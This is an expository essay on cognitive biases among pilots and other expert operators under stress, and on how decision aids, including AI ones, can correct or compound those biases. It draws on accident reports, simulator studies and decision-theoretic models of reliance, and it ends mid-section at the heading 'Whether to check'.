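# Cognitive biases in expert operators and the effect of AI decision support under stress

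## Who are expert operators, and how do machines advise them?

A cognitive bias is a systematic, rather than random, departure of judgment from what the available evidence supports. Pilots, air traffic controllers and air-defence officers have such biases like anyone else, but their errors can kill people within minutes. Many of them use decision aids, which are systems, with or without artificial intelligence (AI), that give an operator a warning, an assessment or a recommended action. An aid can correct a biased judgment, leave it unchanged, or cause an error that the operator would not have made without it.

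Suppose an airliner flying from Tenerife to mainland Europe loses an engine over the sea. While the pilots are dealing with it, they learn that a passenger has severe chest pain and that a doctor on board suspects a heart attack. They have minutes to choose an airport. A cockpit tablet ranks the options by runway, weather, fuel and flying time, and puts Casablanca, the closest, first. The pilots would prefer Faro in Portugal, where they expect better treatment for the passenger and easier onward travel for everyone else. But with one engine out, a 16-knot crosswind that was no concern an hour ago may matter a great deal. The pilots have to decide whether to accept the first option, consider others on the list, or ignore the tablet. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) put 32 professional pilots through these two emergencies separately in a simulator, some of them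 with a similar ranking aid.

Expert operators are trained professionals who control or direct a hazardous system in real time, such as pilots, controllers, air-defence officers and fire commanders. A radiologist reading a scan is not one, however skilled, because the radiologist can take more time. Expertise is harder to verify than training. Kahneman and Klein point out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that researchers who study professionals in the field usually call someone an expert when colleagues do, based on a record of good outcomes. Researchers who study biases prefer to compare the professional with a statistical model that makes the best use of the same information. The second test is much harsher, since an experienced clinician can outperform every novice and still do worse than a simple formula. That gap is one place where a decision aid might help.

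"High stress" covers several different burdens. Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan (2015) write in *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance* that pilots in an emergency must carry out procedures they seldom practise and choose a course of action while in danger, often with too much to do, too little time and ambiguous indications. The NASA review *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance* adds noise, heat and fatigue. Surprise is another burden. The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, describes airline pilots who reacted to a sudden critical situation wrongly, too late or not at all, and suggests that freezing and denial after a severe startle may be more common than the industry realises. These burdens can occur separately. A controller at four in the morning may be exhausted but under no time pressure and in no personal danger, while the crew over the Atlantic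 may be well rested but in danger and short of time. A finding about one kind of stress therefore may not hold for another.

### One option at a time

In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) doubted that commanders at a fire follow textbook decision theory, in which a person lists the options, scores each one on every dimension that matters and takes the highest total. They interviewed 26 fire commanders, who had 23 years of experience on average, about 32 challenging incidents, and identified 156 points at which more than one course of action existed. The researchers found signs that the commander had compared options at fewer than 12% of those points. At over 80%, the commander had recognised a familiar type of situation and done what that type calls for. About 78% of the decisions took less than a minute, and the commanders rarely thought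 of themselves as making decisions.

The recognition-primed decision model came out of these interviews. In this model, cues in the situation match a pattern in the expert's memory, which brings a plausible action to mind. The expert then imagines carrying out that action to see whether it would work in this situation. If it would, the expert does it. If it has a flaw, the expert amends it, and tests a second option in the same way only if no amendment works. In the airliner, the captain recognises a situation that calls for a long runway and a good hospital, and Faro comes to mind. She imagines the approach on one engine in that crosswind, finds nothing that rules it out, and turns without comparing Faro with any other airport.

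An expert who knows a pattern well also notices when it breaks. One of the commanders led his crew into a house and sprayed water on what looked like the seat of the fire, but it had less effect than he expected. The house was growing intensely hot, yet it was oddly quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues thought instead that he knew how heat, noise and the response to water normally go together, and had registered a mismatch before he could say what it was.

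The method is fast because there is only one option to think about. The fire study did not measure its accuracy. The study relied on the commanders' memories, and the researchers coded the answers without formally checking whether coders agreed. They also came across some errors of judgment. Kahneman and Klein give better grounds for expecting accuracy. Kahneman had spent much of his career on the failures of intuition and Klein on its successes, but they agree that most intuitive judgments turn out well and that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must offer cues that reliably go with what is happening or about to happen, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them. Much of flying plausibly meets both conditions.

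But experts can be skilled at some parts of their job and not others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". The pilots whom Zhang and colleagues recruited had a median of 2,500 flying hours but had carried out a median of only 1.5 diversions. They had had ample opportunity to learn how an aircraft handles, but almost none to learn which alternate airport turns out well. Kahneman and Klein also find no subjective marker that separates good hunches from bad ones, and they consider confidence a poor guide to accuracy.

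### From warning to action

Different kinds of aid enter this process at different points. Some only alert the operator, for example that cabin pressure is falling or that two aircraft are converging, and the operator works out the rest. Others assess the situation. One version of the diversion tablet highlights airports in yellow and red for problems such as a wet runway or a strong crosswind, and the pilots draw their own conclusion. Aids that recommend go straight to the conclusion, for example by displaying Casablanca as the airport to divert to.

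For an expert who decides by recognition, a recommendation is very different from a highlight, even though the two look similar on a screen. The expert normally starts from cues and arrives at an option. A recommendation supplies the option first, and the pilot then reasons backward to the evidence, asking whether anything counts against Casablanca rather than where to land. If experts tend to test one option rather than weigh several, it seems likely that the first option has a considerable advantage, and an aid can supply one very quickly.

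Some systems act as well as advise. Thurber (2025) reported in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* that Garmin's Autoland, which can take over an aircraft and land it, was first activated in service on 20 December 2025 in Colorado. The aircraft, a twin-engine Beechcraft, had lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. According to the aircraft operator's account in King Air Magazine, the system engaged by itself when the cabin altitude passed its limit, selected an airport, flew there and broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. The broadcast was wrong, as both pilots were conscious and had put on their oxygen masks. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that after some initial confusion, the pilots chose to monitor the system rather than disengage it, and it landed safely. Even when a system acts, then, the operator may still have to judge whether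 to step in.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, divides the field differently, using four levels for AI in aviation. Level 0 systems process information automatically with no link to a decision, and level 1 systems help people gather information, analyse it or decide. Level 2 systems take decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, and level 3 systems operate with little or no human involvement in real time. The scale is based on how much authority the machine has. It is coarse for explaining human error, because a wet-runway highlight and a ranked list of airports can both be level 1. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the agency opened a three-month public consultation in November 2025 on its first regulatory proposal for AI, which is meant to help prepare for future requirements on AI assistance and human-AI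 teaming.

### What machine learning changes

Decision aids existed long before machine learning, and even those that don't use it can be hard to understand. The diversion tablet ranked airports by a weighted sum of scores for each criterion, which the researchers tuned by hand. There were so many criteria that a pilot could still hardly work out why one airport ranked above another. A machine learning system derives its rules from examples rather than from an engineer, so there may be no readable formula to check.

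A failed instrument often shows visible signs of failure, such as a stuck needle or a blank display. A learned model that goes wrong usually still produces an answer in the normal form, and it may attach high confidence to it. The diversion study shows what a plausible error looks like, although its aid was not a learned one. In one scenario, a power cut closes Hamburg airport and the tablet recommends Hanover, the usual alternate, which has good ground connections for the passengers. But the other flights bound for Hamburg would choose Hanover too, and in the real event behind the scenario, Hanover filled up. The aid's criteria did not include traffic. Nothing on the screen looked wrong, so a pilot could catch the problem only by thinking of traffic unprompted.

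Looking inside the model may not help either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 experts contributed, that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that the techniques for explaining a model's workings can mislead. They are writing about general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. A small model that reads engine sensors may well be easier to examine.

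The other difficulty is reliability. Mature safety-critical industries often hold their equipment to a numerical standard, but according to the same assessment, nobody can yet give a comparable guarantee for general-purpose AI systems. Performance in tests predicts performance in use rather poorly. In a medical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models with strong test scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. For a pilot, this means that fifty good recommendations are weaker evidence than they seem that the next will be good, if it comes in weather or traffic unlike anything in the training examples.

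### Names for the errors

The central term, automation bias, dates from the 1990s, when Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, began joint research on automated aids. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) describe automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The operator uses the aid's output as a mental shortcut instead of searching for and weighing information. A first officer who reads "Casablanca" off the tablet and starts the turn without checking the weather or considering hospitals has done this. The 1996 definition covers only errors, but the first officer's reasoning is the same when Casablanca happens to be a good choice.

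In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the work, Skitka describes two ways this can go wrong. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, a fuel monitor fails to flag a leak, and a crew that would once have compared the gauges with the flight plan does not notice until the tank is low. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice when other available information contradicts it, or when nobody checked. For example, a fire warning comes on for the left engine, and the crew shuts it down even though the engine's other readings are all normal. Mosier and colleagues had already found both errors among pilots, in their own reports and in flight simulators. Skitka's experiment with 80 undergraduates suggests that omission errors are more than ordinary inattention. Participants with a monitoring aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events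 it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for those without an aid.

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes call for. Some reduction in checking is reasonable, since an aid that needs constant supervision saves little work. But a captain who stops comparing the autopilot's altitude with the one the controller assigned, because the two have matched for months, is complacent even on flights where nothing goes wrong.

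Bengio and colleagues write that automation bias "persists with new AI tools" and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Annotation is very different from landing an aircraft, and the aviation evidence in the same passage concerns automation without AI.

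The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, rejecting an aid's advice when following it would give better results. For example, a captain who once had a poor recommendation from the tablet might reject its correct calculation that headwinds leave too little fuel for the airport he prefers. Choosing Faro over Casablanca would not by itself be aversion, because those pilots had reasons that the ranking left out. Researchers also use the terms overreliance, for following an aid when it is wrong, and underreliance, for rejecting it when it is right. Both terms apply only if someone can tell whether the aid was right, and Zhang and colleagues remark that most diversion decisions have no inherently right answer.

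An operator should have calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the aid is in the situation at hand. For example, a pilot bound for the closed airport at Hamburg accepts the tablet's figures for runway length and fuel at Hanover, but asks air traffic control how many other aircraft are heading there. She can do this because she knows the tablet has no traffic data. With a learned model, even the people who built it may not know which situations it handles well.

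## Which biases do experts show under stress, before any AI is involved?

A decision aid can correct only errors that operators would otherwise make, so it matters which errors pilots make without one. Four recur in the literature on flying: sticking too long with a plan, favouring evidence that supports it, relying too heavily on an initial figure, and focusing on one problem while losing track of everything else. The evidence is uneven because the best-controlled experiments on biased judgment did not put pilots under stress, and much of the evidence on crews in real danger comes from accident reports, which cover flights that ended badly.

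### Pressing on with the plan

The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 accidents in which the crew's behaviour was a cause, and found tactical decision errors in 25 of them. Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, re-examined these cases and found that crews had commonly carried on with the original plan when conditions suggested changing it would be wiser, for example by continuing a landing when they might have climbed away and tried again. According to *Continuation Bias*, on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, decisions to continue made up almost 75% of the tactical decision errors in the 37 accidents.

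Plan continuation bias is the tendency to continue with a plan after conditions no longer suit it. SKYbrary's *Plan Continuation Bias* (2026) describes the tendency as unconscious, which distinguishes it from a captain's deliberate choice to take a risk. Researchers writing for the Flight Safety Foundation found it among the most common themes in 19 airline accidents. One was American Airlines Flight 1420, which ran off the runway at Little Rock in 1999 after the crew continued their approach into a thunderstorm.

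Orasanu and Martin hypothesize four causes, one of which is ambiguity. Weather usually worsens gradually, so there may be no single moment when the plan has clearly failed, and the crew's understanding lags behind the actual conditions. A captain also has to justify the cost of diverting, which is harder when the threat is unclear.

Crews may also underestimate the risk because they have succeeded before. A pilot who has often landed in bad weather at an Alaskan airport expects the next landing to go the same way, and is usually right. Orasanu and Martin borrow the term "frequency gambling" for this. They also cite Schuch's work on mid-air collisions, which tend to involve experienced pilots. Schuch concluded that these pilots had stopped scanning the sky after enough flights without incident.

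The other two causes are conflicting goals and a failure to think ahead. Punctuality, fuel savings and the opinion of other pilots can all discourage a crew from diverting. As the situation deteriorates, the crew has less time to think and may never consider where its present course leads.

Orasanu and Martin add a possible explanation from research on framing, which found that people tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains but accept it when choosing between losses. Suppose a crew ten miles from the runway sees a storm near the far end. They will certainly lose time and fuel if they divert, but may lose nothing if they continue. If they see the choice this way, they have a reason to gamble that they would not have had when comparing two safe airports before take-off. Orasanu and Martin pose this as a question, and it cannot be settled from the accident reports because they do not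 record how the crew framed the choice.

### Looking for support

Confirmation bias is seeking or crediting evidence that supports what one already believes. A pilot who hopes to reach the destination can test the idea "I can continue" by looking for signs that it is true or signs that it is false. Looking for supporting signs works well enough most of the time, but it fails when those signs would be present even if the idea were false. For example, a pilot may correctly observe that the air beneath a rain shower is clear and still be unable to get through because the cloud is too low. In this situation, confirmation bias would lead the pilot into the cloud.

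Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after its airspeed readings became unreliable. *Cognitive Bias*, by Malta's air accident investigation bureau (BAAI), attributes the crew's control inputs partly to their belief, despite clear stall warnings, that the aircraft was flying too fast. A stall is a loss of lift that comes from flying too slowly or with the nose too high. The crew died in the crash, so they cannot confirm what they believed.

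In *Flights into Deteriorating Weather Conditions*, Walmsley (2016) tested the bias directly in 278 pilots. He was concerned with pilots who enter cloud while flying under visual flight rules, which means flying by looking outside. Each participant saw five photographs taken through a cockpit window in marginal weather. In one scenario, a passenger feels airsick, the nearest suitable alternative is an hour away, and the pilot must choose which of three statements is most useful for deciding whether it is safe to continue. Two support continuing: the pilot can see through the shower, and another aircraft flew the route safely ten minutes ago. The third is that the pilot will almost certainly end up in cloud.

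The pilots chose the contrary statement an average of 1.78 times out of five. There were two supporting statements for every contrary one, so someone choosing at random would average 1.66, and the difference was not statistically significant. Walmsley nevertheless writes of an overwhelming preference for confirmatory evidence, and notes that about 70% of the pilots chose the contrary statement less than half the time, but about 79% of people choosing at random would have done the same. *Cognitive Biases in Visual Pilots' Weather-Related Decision Making*, the journal article Walmsley published with Andrew Gilbey, more cautiously reports no evidence that pilots favoured disconfirmatory evidence.

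The average also hides differences between pilots. If they had chosen at random, about 37 would have made no contrary choices and about one would have made five. In fact, 69 made none and 14 made five. Some pilots therefore seem to have consistently looked for supporting evidence, and others for contrary evidence. Pilots who had ever flown into cloud without an instrument flight plan made fewer contrary choices than those who never had (1.46 against 1.96). Perhaps the habit of looking for support led them into the cloud, or perhaps getting out safely made them less worried about it. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

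The contrary statement may also not always have been the best choice. In two scenarios it described something that *may* happen, such as a dark cloud producing heavy rain, which would not rule out the flight. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that many pilots do not look for a fact that could rule out the flight, but weak evidence that pilots in general prefer supporting information.

### The first figure

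One morning in June 2015, the 8:21 forecast for Hamilton Airport in New Zealand gave 30 km of visibility and a few clouds at 3,000 feet. At 9:30 the cloud base was 200 feet, below the 500 feet that Walmsley gives as the minimum for visual flight. An updated forecast appeared an hour later. A pilot who read the first forecast and took off would have approached Hamilton expecting cloud at 3,000 feet.

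Anchoring means staying too close to the first figure or option one is given. Kahneman and Klein explain it as an effect of memory. People asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 think of Mercedes and BMWs, while people asked about $30,000 think of Volkswagens. Both groups then estimate the average price from the cars that came to mind. Their estimates can differ by as much as half the gap between the two figures, and people influenced this way confidently deny it.

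Walmsley gave 201 pilots a forecast and then a simulated view from the cockpit. In all five scenarios the true cloud base was 2,500 feet and the true visibility was 16 km; only the forecast varied. Good forecasts put the cloud base at 3,800 feet on average, and poor ones put it at 1,200. The pilots estimated the cloud base at 2,468 feet after a good forecast and 1,756 feet after a poor one, a difference of about 700 feet, or roughly 27% of the gap between the forecasts. They estimated visibility at 15.5 km after a good forecast and 11.5 km after a poor one. They were equally confident whichever forecast they had read.

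Experience did not reduce the effect. Pilots with more than 1,000 flying hours shifted their cloud estimates about as much as the others, and their visibility estimates somewhat more. But 1,000 hours is a modest standard of expertise, and the sample averaged only 832. Most participants held a student or private licence, which makes the result harder to apply to airline captains and air-defence officers, although the 26 holders of an airline transport licence showed much the same effect.

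The finding is harder to interpret than it looks, for two reasons. First, the pilots who read the good forecast judged the cloud almost exactly right, and all of the error was among those who read the poor one. Without a group that saw no forecast, it is unclear whether the good forecast biased anyone or only offset a tendency to judge cloud too low. Second, cloud height is hard to judge from a still picture, so a sensible pilot would give some weight to a meteorologist's figure. The pilots knew that the forecast dated from before the flight but not how old it was, so it is hard to say how much weight was too much.

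The effect on the decision itself was small. On a nine-point scale of whether it was safe to continue, the pilots averaged 6.62 after a good forecast and 6.17 after a poor one. Even the lower estimates were far above the legal minimum. In weather close to that minimum, an error of 700 feet could determine whether a pilot turns back, but Walmsley did not test such weather.

### Attention on one problem

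In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 became absorbed in a faulty landing gear indicator light while the aircraft gradually descended into the ground. Their instruments showed the altitude throughout. BAAI calls this fixation. The more general term is attentional narrowing, in which a person under stress takes in fewer sources of information and concentrates on whatever seems most pressing.

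Unlike the other three biases, this one affects what the pilot notices, and the pilot's judgment may be perfectly sound given that information. It also makes the other biases worse, because a crew that no longer looks at the weather display won't see anything there that could change its mind.

In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 professional pilots fly a light twin-engine aircraft alone through eight scenarios in a simulator. In one, heavy cargo broke loose after take-off and slid to the tail with a loud scrape, pitching the nose up violently. In another, lightning struck with a flash and a bang. Two scenarios were uneventful. While flying, the pilots heard a series of numbers and had to click a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. They continued this task for 28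 seconds after each event, then rated how much the event had startled and surprised them.

The more startled pilots were, the more slowly they responded to a side task. This fits the idea that frightened pilots have less attention for anything except the immediate threat, but does not prove it, because the pilots knew the side task came second to flying and the researchers did not report which instruments the pilots neglected. The pilots also rated their own startle after the event, when they knew how it had gone.

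### Four kinds of pressure

Pilots under time pressure can check fewer cues, and how much this matters depends on which ones they drop. Walmsley cites research by Wiggins and O'Hare in which experienced pilots made weather decisions with fewer but more specific cues than novices. An expert may therefore lose little by checking fewer cues in a familiar situation, but in an unfamiliar one, the cue that matters may be one the expert has learned to skip.

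Under stress, people consider fewer options as well as fewer cues. Orasanu and Martin explain that stress makes it harder to bring several hypotheses to mind and leaves less working memory for comparing them. People fall back on their most familiar response, but serious malfunctions are rare, so the correct response to one is often unfamiliar. Orasanu and Martin give the example of a crew that shuts down the wrong engine and does not recognise the mistake.

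Overload causes a different problem, called inattentional deafness, in which a busy pilot can fail to hear an audible alarm. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* gives two older explanations for unanswered alarms. Pilots may have stopped believing a system that gives too many false alarms, or the noise may be so unpleasant that they think first of silencing it. Neither explains every case found in accident reports and simulators. A third explanation is that a demanding task can use up so much of the brain's limited capacity that the sound never registers.

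*Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making* (2025) cites work by Dehais and colleagues, in simulators and in real flight, to support this explanation. Air traffic controllers are also at risk, since their screens already take most of their attention. To an observer, a controller who did not hear an alarm looks the same as one who heard it and decided to ignore it. The difference matters because fewer false alarms would help a controller who has stopped trusting the system but would do less for one who never heard the alarm. To tell the two apart, researchers measure the P300, an electrical response in the brain about a third of a second after a stimulus. According to *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, this response is weaker when people miss an alarm. The signal is still too noisy to detect missed alarms as they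 happen in real operations.

*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto et al., 2023) adopts Annemarie Landman's definition of surprise as a response to an event that is hard to explain at first and forces a person to change their understanding of the situation. Startle is the quick bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. An instrument that quietly stops updating can surprise a pilot without startling them, while an expected clap of thunder can startle a pilot without surprising them. Startle can disrupt complex movements for up to ten seconds and thinking for thirty to sixty seconds. Surprise lasts until the pilot has worked out what is going on, which may take much longer.

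Casner, Geven and Williams tested how surprise affects airline pilots' responses to events they have trained for. They gave 18 pilots a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure on take-off, all standard training exercises. Diarra and colleagues report that the pilots responded more slowly and carried out the procedures less well when the event was unexpected. Since the pilots had the skills, they probably had trouble recognising which one they needed. EASA goes further in a study of startle and surprise, saying that a pilot may discard a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind.

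Chen and colleagues, however, found no significant link between surprise and how quickly pilots answered in the number task. The two results are compatible, because sorting odd numbers from even ones does not require understanding the aircraft. A pilot could do it at normal speed while mistaken about why the nose was rising. Pilots who come to a simulator expecting something to go wrong are also hard to surprise, and Chen and colleagues call for better ways to surprise them.

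Fatigue has the weakest evidence of the four. BAAI states that tired pilots rely more on habit and mental shortcuts, so two equally trained pilots may decide differently because one has slept. This is plausible, and it would make a tired pilot less likely to check a mistaken first impression, but the bureau's article is a general overview with no measurements.

### When a hunch deserves trust

Pilots still need not distrust every quick judgment, since the fire commanders who acted on familiar patterns were using a method that normally works. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus among researchers that expert judgment is real but develops only under certain conditions. According to Kahneman and Klein, these conditions are reliable cues and enough opportunity to learn them. That opportunity includes good feedback, because practice without it teaches very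 little.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein cite nurses who recognised life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Some of their cues were not yet in the medical literature. The infants showed early signs, and the nurses had seen many infants and soon learned which ones were ill. Forecasting political events decades ahead fails the first condition because there are no cues to learn.

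Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from their environment. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he was infecting the patients himself. He felt each patient's tongue to confirm his hunch and did not wash his hands between patients.

Ordinary flying does well on both counts because an aircraft responds to the controls the same way every time, and the pilot sees the response within seconds. James Shanteau's survey of occupations, which Kahneman and Klein cite, lists test pilots among the professionals with genuine expertise and stockbrokers among those without it.

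A rare emergency usually fails both conditions. In the simulator scenario with loose cargo, a violent pitch-up after take-off could come from shifting weight, a jammed control or a faulty trim setting, and these may look alike in the few seconds the pilot has. The physics is regular, but the cues available in time don't reliably indicate the cause. Hardly any pilot has had cargo break loose even once, let alone often enough to learn from it. Expert firefighters are in the same position in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding, because their experience comes from other kinds of fire.

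Training can supply some of the missing practice. Every airline pilot rehearses an engine failure on take-off. But if the instructor has announced it, or the pilot can guess it from the syllabus, the pilot practises responding to the failure but not recognising it. That would explain why the pilots in the experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams did worse when they weren't expecting the event.

Pilots also get misleading feedback on their decisions about weather. A crew that flies through the edge of a storm and lands safely learns that it was fine to do so, and other crews learn the same. Over hundreds of such flights, a pilot can become more confident without getting any better at judging storms. Walmsley cites studies of commercial flights by Rhoda and Pawlak, which suggest that pilots rely heavily on what happened to the aircraft ahead when they decide whether to fly through bad weather,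 especially near their destination. Yet Orasanu and Martin point out that one aircraft may land safely in wind shear conditions and the next may not.

According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often reflects how consistent the available information is, and poor information can be very consistent. Still, an expert who notices that a situation doesn't fit the usual pattern can slow down and reason, if there is time.

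### Is it bias or a bad outcome?

Continuing toward the runway works on nearly every flight, so it may be misleading to call it a bias only on the flight where it fails. Investigators know about the crash when they review the crew's decisions. They can see which cue mattered, while the crew had dozens of cues and no reason to single that one out. The researchers who studied the 19 airline accidents for the Flight Safety Foundation argue that other skilled crews who knew only what the accident crews knew at each moment would be vulnerable to similar decisions and errors. For that reason, they say, a label such as "plan continuation bias" should not be a verdict on the individuals.

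Good evidence shows that knowing the outcome distorts such verdicts. In a third experiment, Walmsley asked 300 pilots to judge other pilots' decisions to fly in doubtful weather, and varied how the flights turned out. The participants tended to judge a decision by its result instead of by how the pilot had made it. They had an average of nearly 3,600 flying hours, far more than those in the anchoring study. In *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*, Dolan (2024) reports the same tendency among experienced pilots in a later study. The bias can lead pilots to condemn a good decision that ended badly, or to excuse a bad one that ended well and miss its lesson. In PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, Walmsley cautions that the participants in another of his studies mostly flew small aircraft and had limited experience, and that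 these biases are unlikely to cause an accident by themselves.

The accident record is also limited to crews who crashed. Those in the 37 accidents had often pressed on, but nobody can calculate how dangerous the habit is without knowing how many other crews pressed on in the same conditions and landed safely.

But a high success rate does little to justify the habit of continuing. Suppose continuing in a certain kind of weather succeeds 999 times in 1,000. A crew with this habit would think it sound, probably for a whole career. An airline whose crews did the same on 300 arrivals a day would lose an aircraft every three or four days. Whether the habit is reasonable depends on how much worse the rare failure is than a diversion, and crews learn almost nothing about the rare failure from their own experience.

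A better way to rule out hindsight is to use tests in which the right answer is set before anybody decides. In the anchoring experiment, Walmsley had set the cloud base at 2,500 feet. Nobody crashed, so there was no outcome from which to reason backward. Two groups looked at the same pictures and gave different answers, and hindsight cannot explain the difference. The unexpected stalls and engine failures also had a correct procedure, written long before the pilots entered the simulator.

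This reply works better for some biases than for others. It works for anchoring, subject to the doubts already mentioned about how much weight a forecast deserves. The confirmation experiment had a logical standard but no correct answer in the same sense. For plan continuation, the bias linked to the most accidents, the evidence here is the accident record.

Orasanu and Martin suggest judging how a crew made a decision rather than how the flight ended. Misreading how much fuel is left is an error whatever happens next, because the amount is a fact. A choice between two airports may have no right answer, so a critic can only ask whether the crew considered the readily available options, took account of the relevant constraints and thought through the consequences. By this standard, a crew that never thought of diverting made an error even if it landed safely, while one that crashed may have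 made no error if it had weighed a diversion and had sound reasons to continue. Orasanu and Martin admit that they found their four causes in accident reports, where the crash had already indicated an error, and that it remained an open question whether anyone could spot the same faults on a flight that ended well. They propose looking for these faults in the incident reports that pilots file voluntarily.

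## When is following a machine's advice a mistake?

Hindsight biases how investigators judge a crew that followed wrong advice, just as it does for a crew that flew into a storm. Once they know that the tablet was wrong, following it looks careless. But even a very good aid is sometimes wrong, and an operator who sensibly relies on it will then be wrong too. Whether she made a mistake depends on how often the aid is right in such cases, how often she is, and how much time and effort it would have taken her to check.

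### A thousand decisions

Suppose a pilot has to choose between two airports, one of which is better. On her own she picks the better one 80% of the time, and the aid picks it 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning the aid is equally likely to err whether she is right or wrong.

Over 1,000 such decisions, the pilot and the aid are both right 720 times and both wrong 20 times. They disagree in the other 260 (26%), and the aid is right in 180 of those (69%). If the pilot knows nothing else about the case, she should follow the aid. She will then abandon a correct judgment 80 times, and each of those would look bad in an accident report, but she would make 180 errors in these disagreements if she always kept to her own view.

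These errors don't show automation bias, because the pilot formed her own judgment, compared it with the aid's and deferred to the better record.

The operator often knows something about the particular case. A pilot who knows that her tablet has no traffic data, for example, has reason to doubt its advice when an airport closes and everyone diverts to Hanover. Since the odds start at 180 to 80 in the aid's favour, the operator should overrule it only if her evidence is at least 2.25 times as likely if she is right as it is if the aid is right. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) proves a related result for aids that are more accurate than their users. Given an assumption about cases where the two agree, the pair outperforms the aid alone only if the user is right more than half the time when overruling it.

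If stress cuts the pilot's accuracy to 70% and leaves the aid's unchanged, the aid is right in 270 of 340 disagreements, or 79%. To justify overruling it, she needs further evidence that is nearly four times as likely if she is right as if the aid is right. It is therefore reasonable for her to defer more, and an experiment in which operators rely more on an aid under stress does not by itself show bias. But the aid may also become less accurate in an emergency, particularly if it is a learned model facing conditions unlike its training examples. If its accuracy also fell to 70%, she and the aid would be equally likely to be right when they disagreed.

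Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, criticise the usual standard for appropriate reliance, which is to follow the aid when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Suppose the unstressed pilot follows the aid in four disagreements out of five, with no sense of which one to reject. In 1,000 cases, she wrongly follows it 64 times and wrongly rejects it 36 times, so she seems to rely on it too much. But she is right 880 times and would be right 900 times if she always followed it, so in terms of accuracy she relies on it too little.

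Guo and colleagues avoid this contradiction by separating two kinds of loss. Reliance loss comes from following an aid too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which online participants answered law school admission questions with AI advice. The participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this only slightly reduced their performance. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance much more, so telling them to trust it less would barely have helped. The participants were not expert operators, but the distinction matters just as much in a cockpit. A pilot who could tell good advice from bad every time would be right in 980 of the 1,000 decisions.

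### When agreement means little

If the pilot's errors are independent of the aid's, both are right in 720 of the 740 cases where they agree, or 97%. A pilot whose own choice matches the tablet's would then have good reason to stop looking.

But suppose the aid errs only in cases that she also gets wrong. She is still right 80% of the time and the aid 90%, but now both are right 800 times and both are wrong 100 times. When they agree, they are right 89% of the time, which is slightly worse than the aid's overall accuracy, so her agreement is no reassurance. The 100 disagreements are now easy to resolve, because the aid is right in every one.

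A shared sensor can produce this pattern. Suppose ice blocks the probe that measures airspeed, and both the captain's display and the aid use its readings. She thinks the aircraft is too fast, and the aid recommends less power. Both rely on the same measurement, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the aircraft is too fast. The captain makes every error that comes from the probe, plus some of her own, such as misreading a dial. A database can have the same effect. If it still lists the full length of a runway that is half closed for construction, a pilot who looks up the airport will think the aircraft can stop there, and the tablet will rank the airport as if it can.

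Economists call the failure to allow for this "correlation neglect". *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how large the error can be. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and independent flags from both raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI only repeats what the doctor saw in the same X-ray, the probability stays at 6.5%.

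Amin and colleagues measure the overlap as the share of the aid's cues that the person already has. If a tablet uses ten cues and the pilot knows seven of them, the overlap is 0.7. In their model, a person who counts the shared cues twice can do worse with a weak aid than with none, even though the aid supplies some new information. They also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as an aid improves, if it keeps drawing on the same pool of information. A more accurate tablet using the same sensors would therefore be no more independent of the pilot.

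This is a mathematical model with simple assumptions. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) provides some evidence on real errors. It reports that people and language models tended to err together in forecasting experiments, strongly in one set and more modestly in another. Prompts meant to make the models err differently did not work reliably. Forecasting is very different from flying, but the result is a reason to test whether human and machine errors are independent rather than assume it.

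### Whether to check

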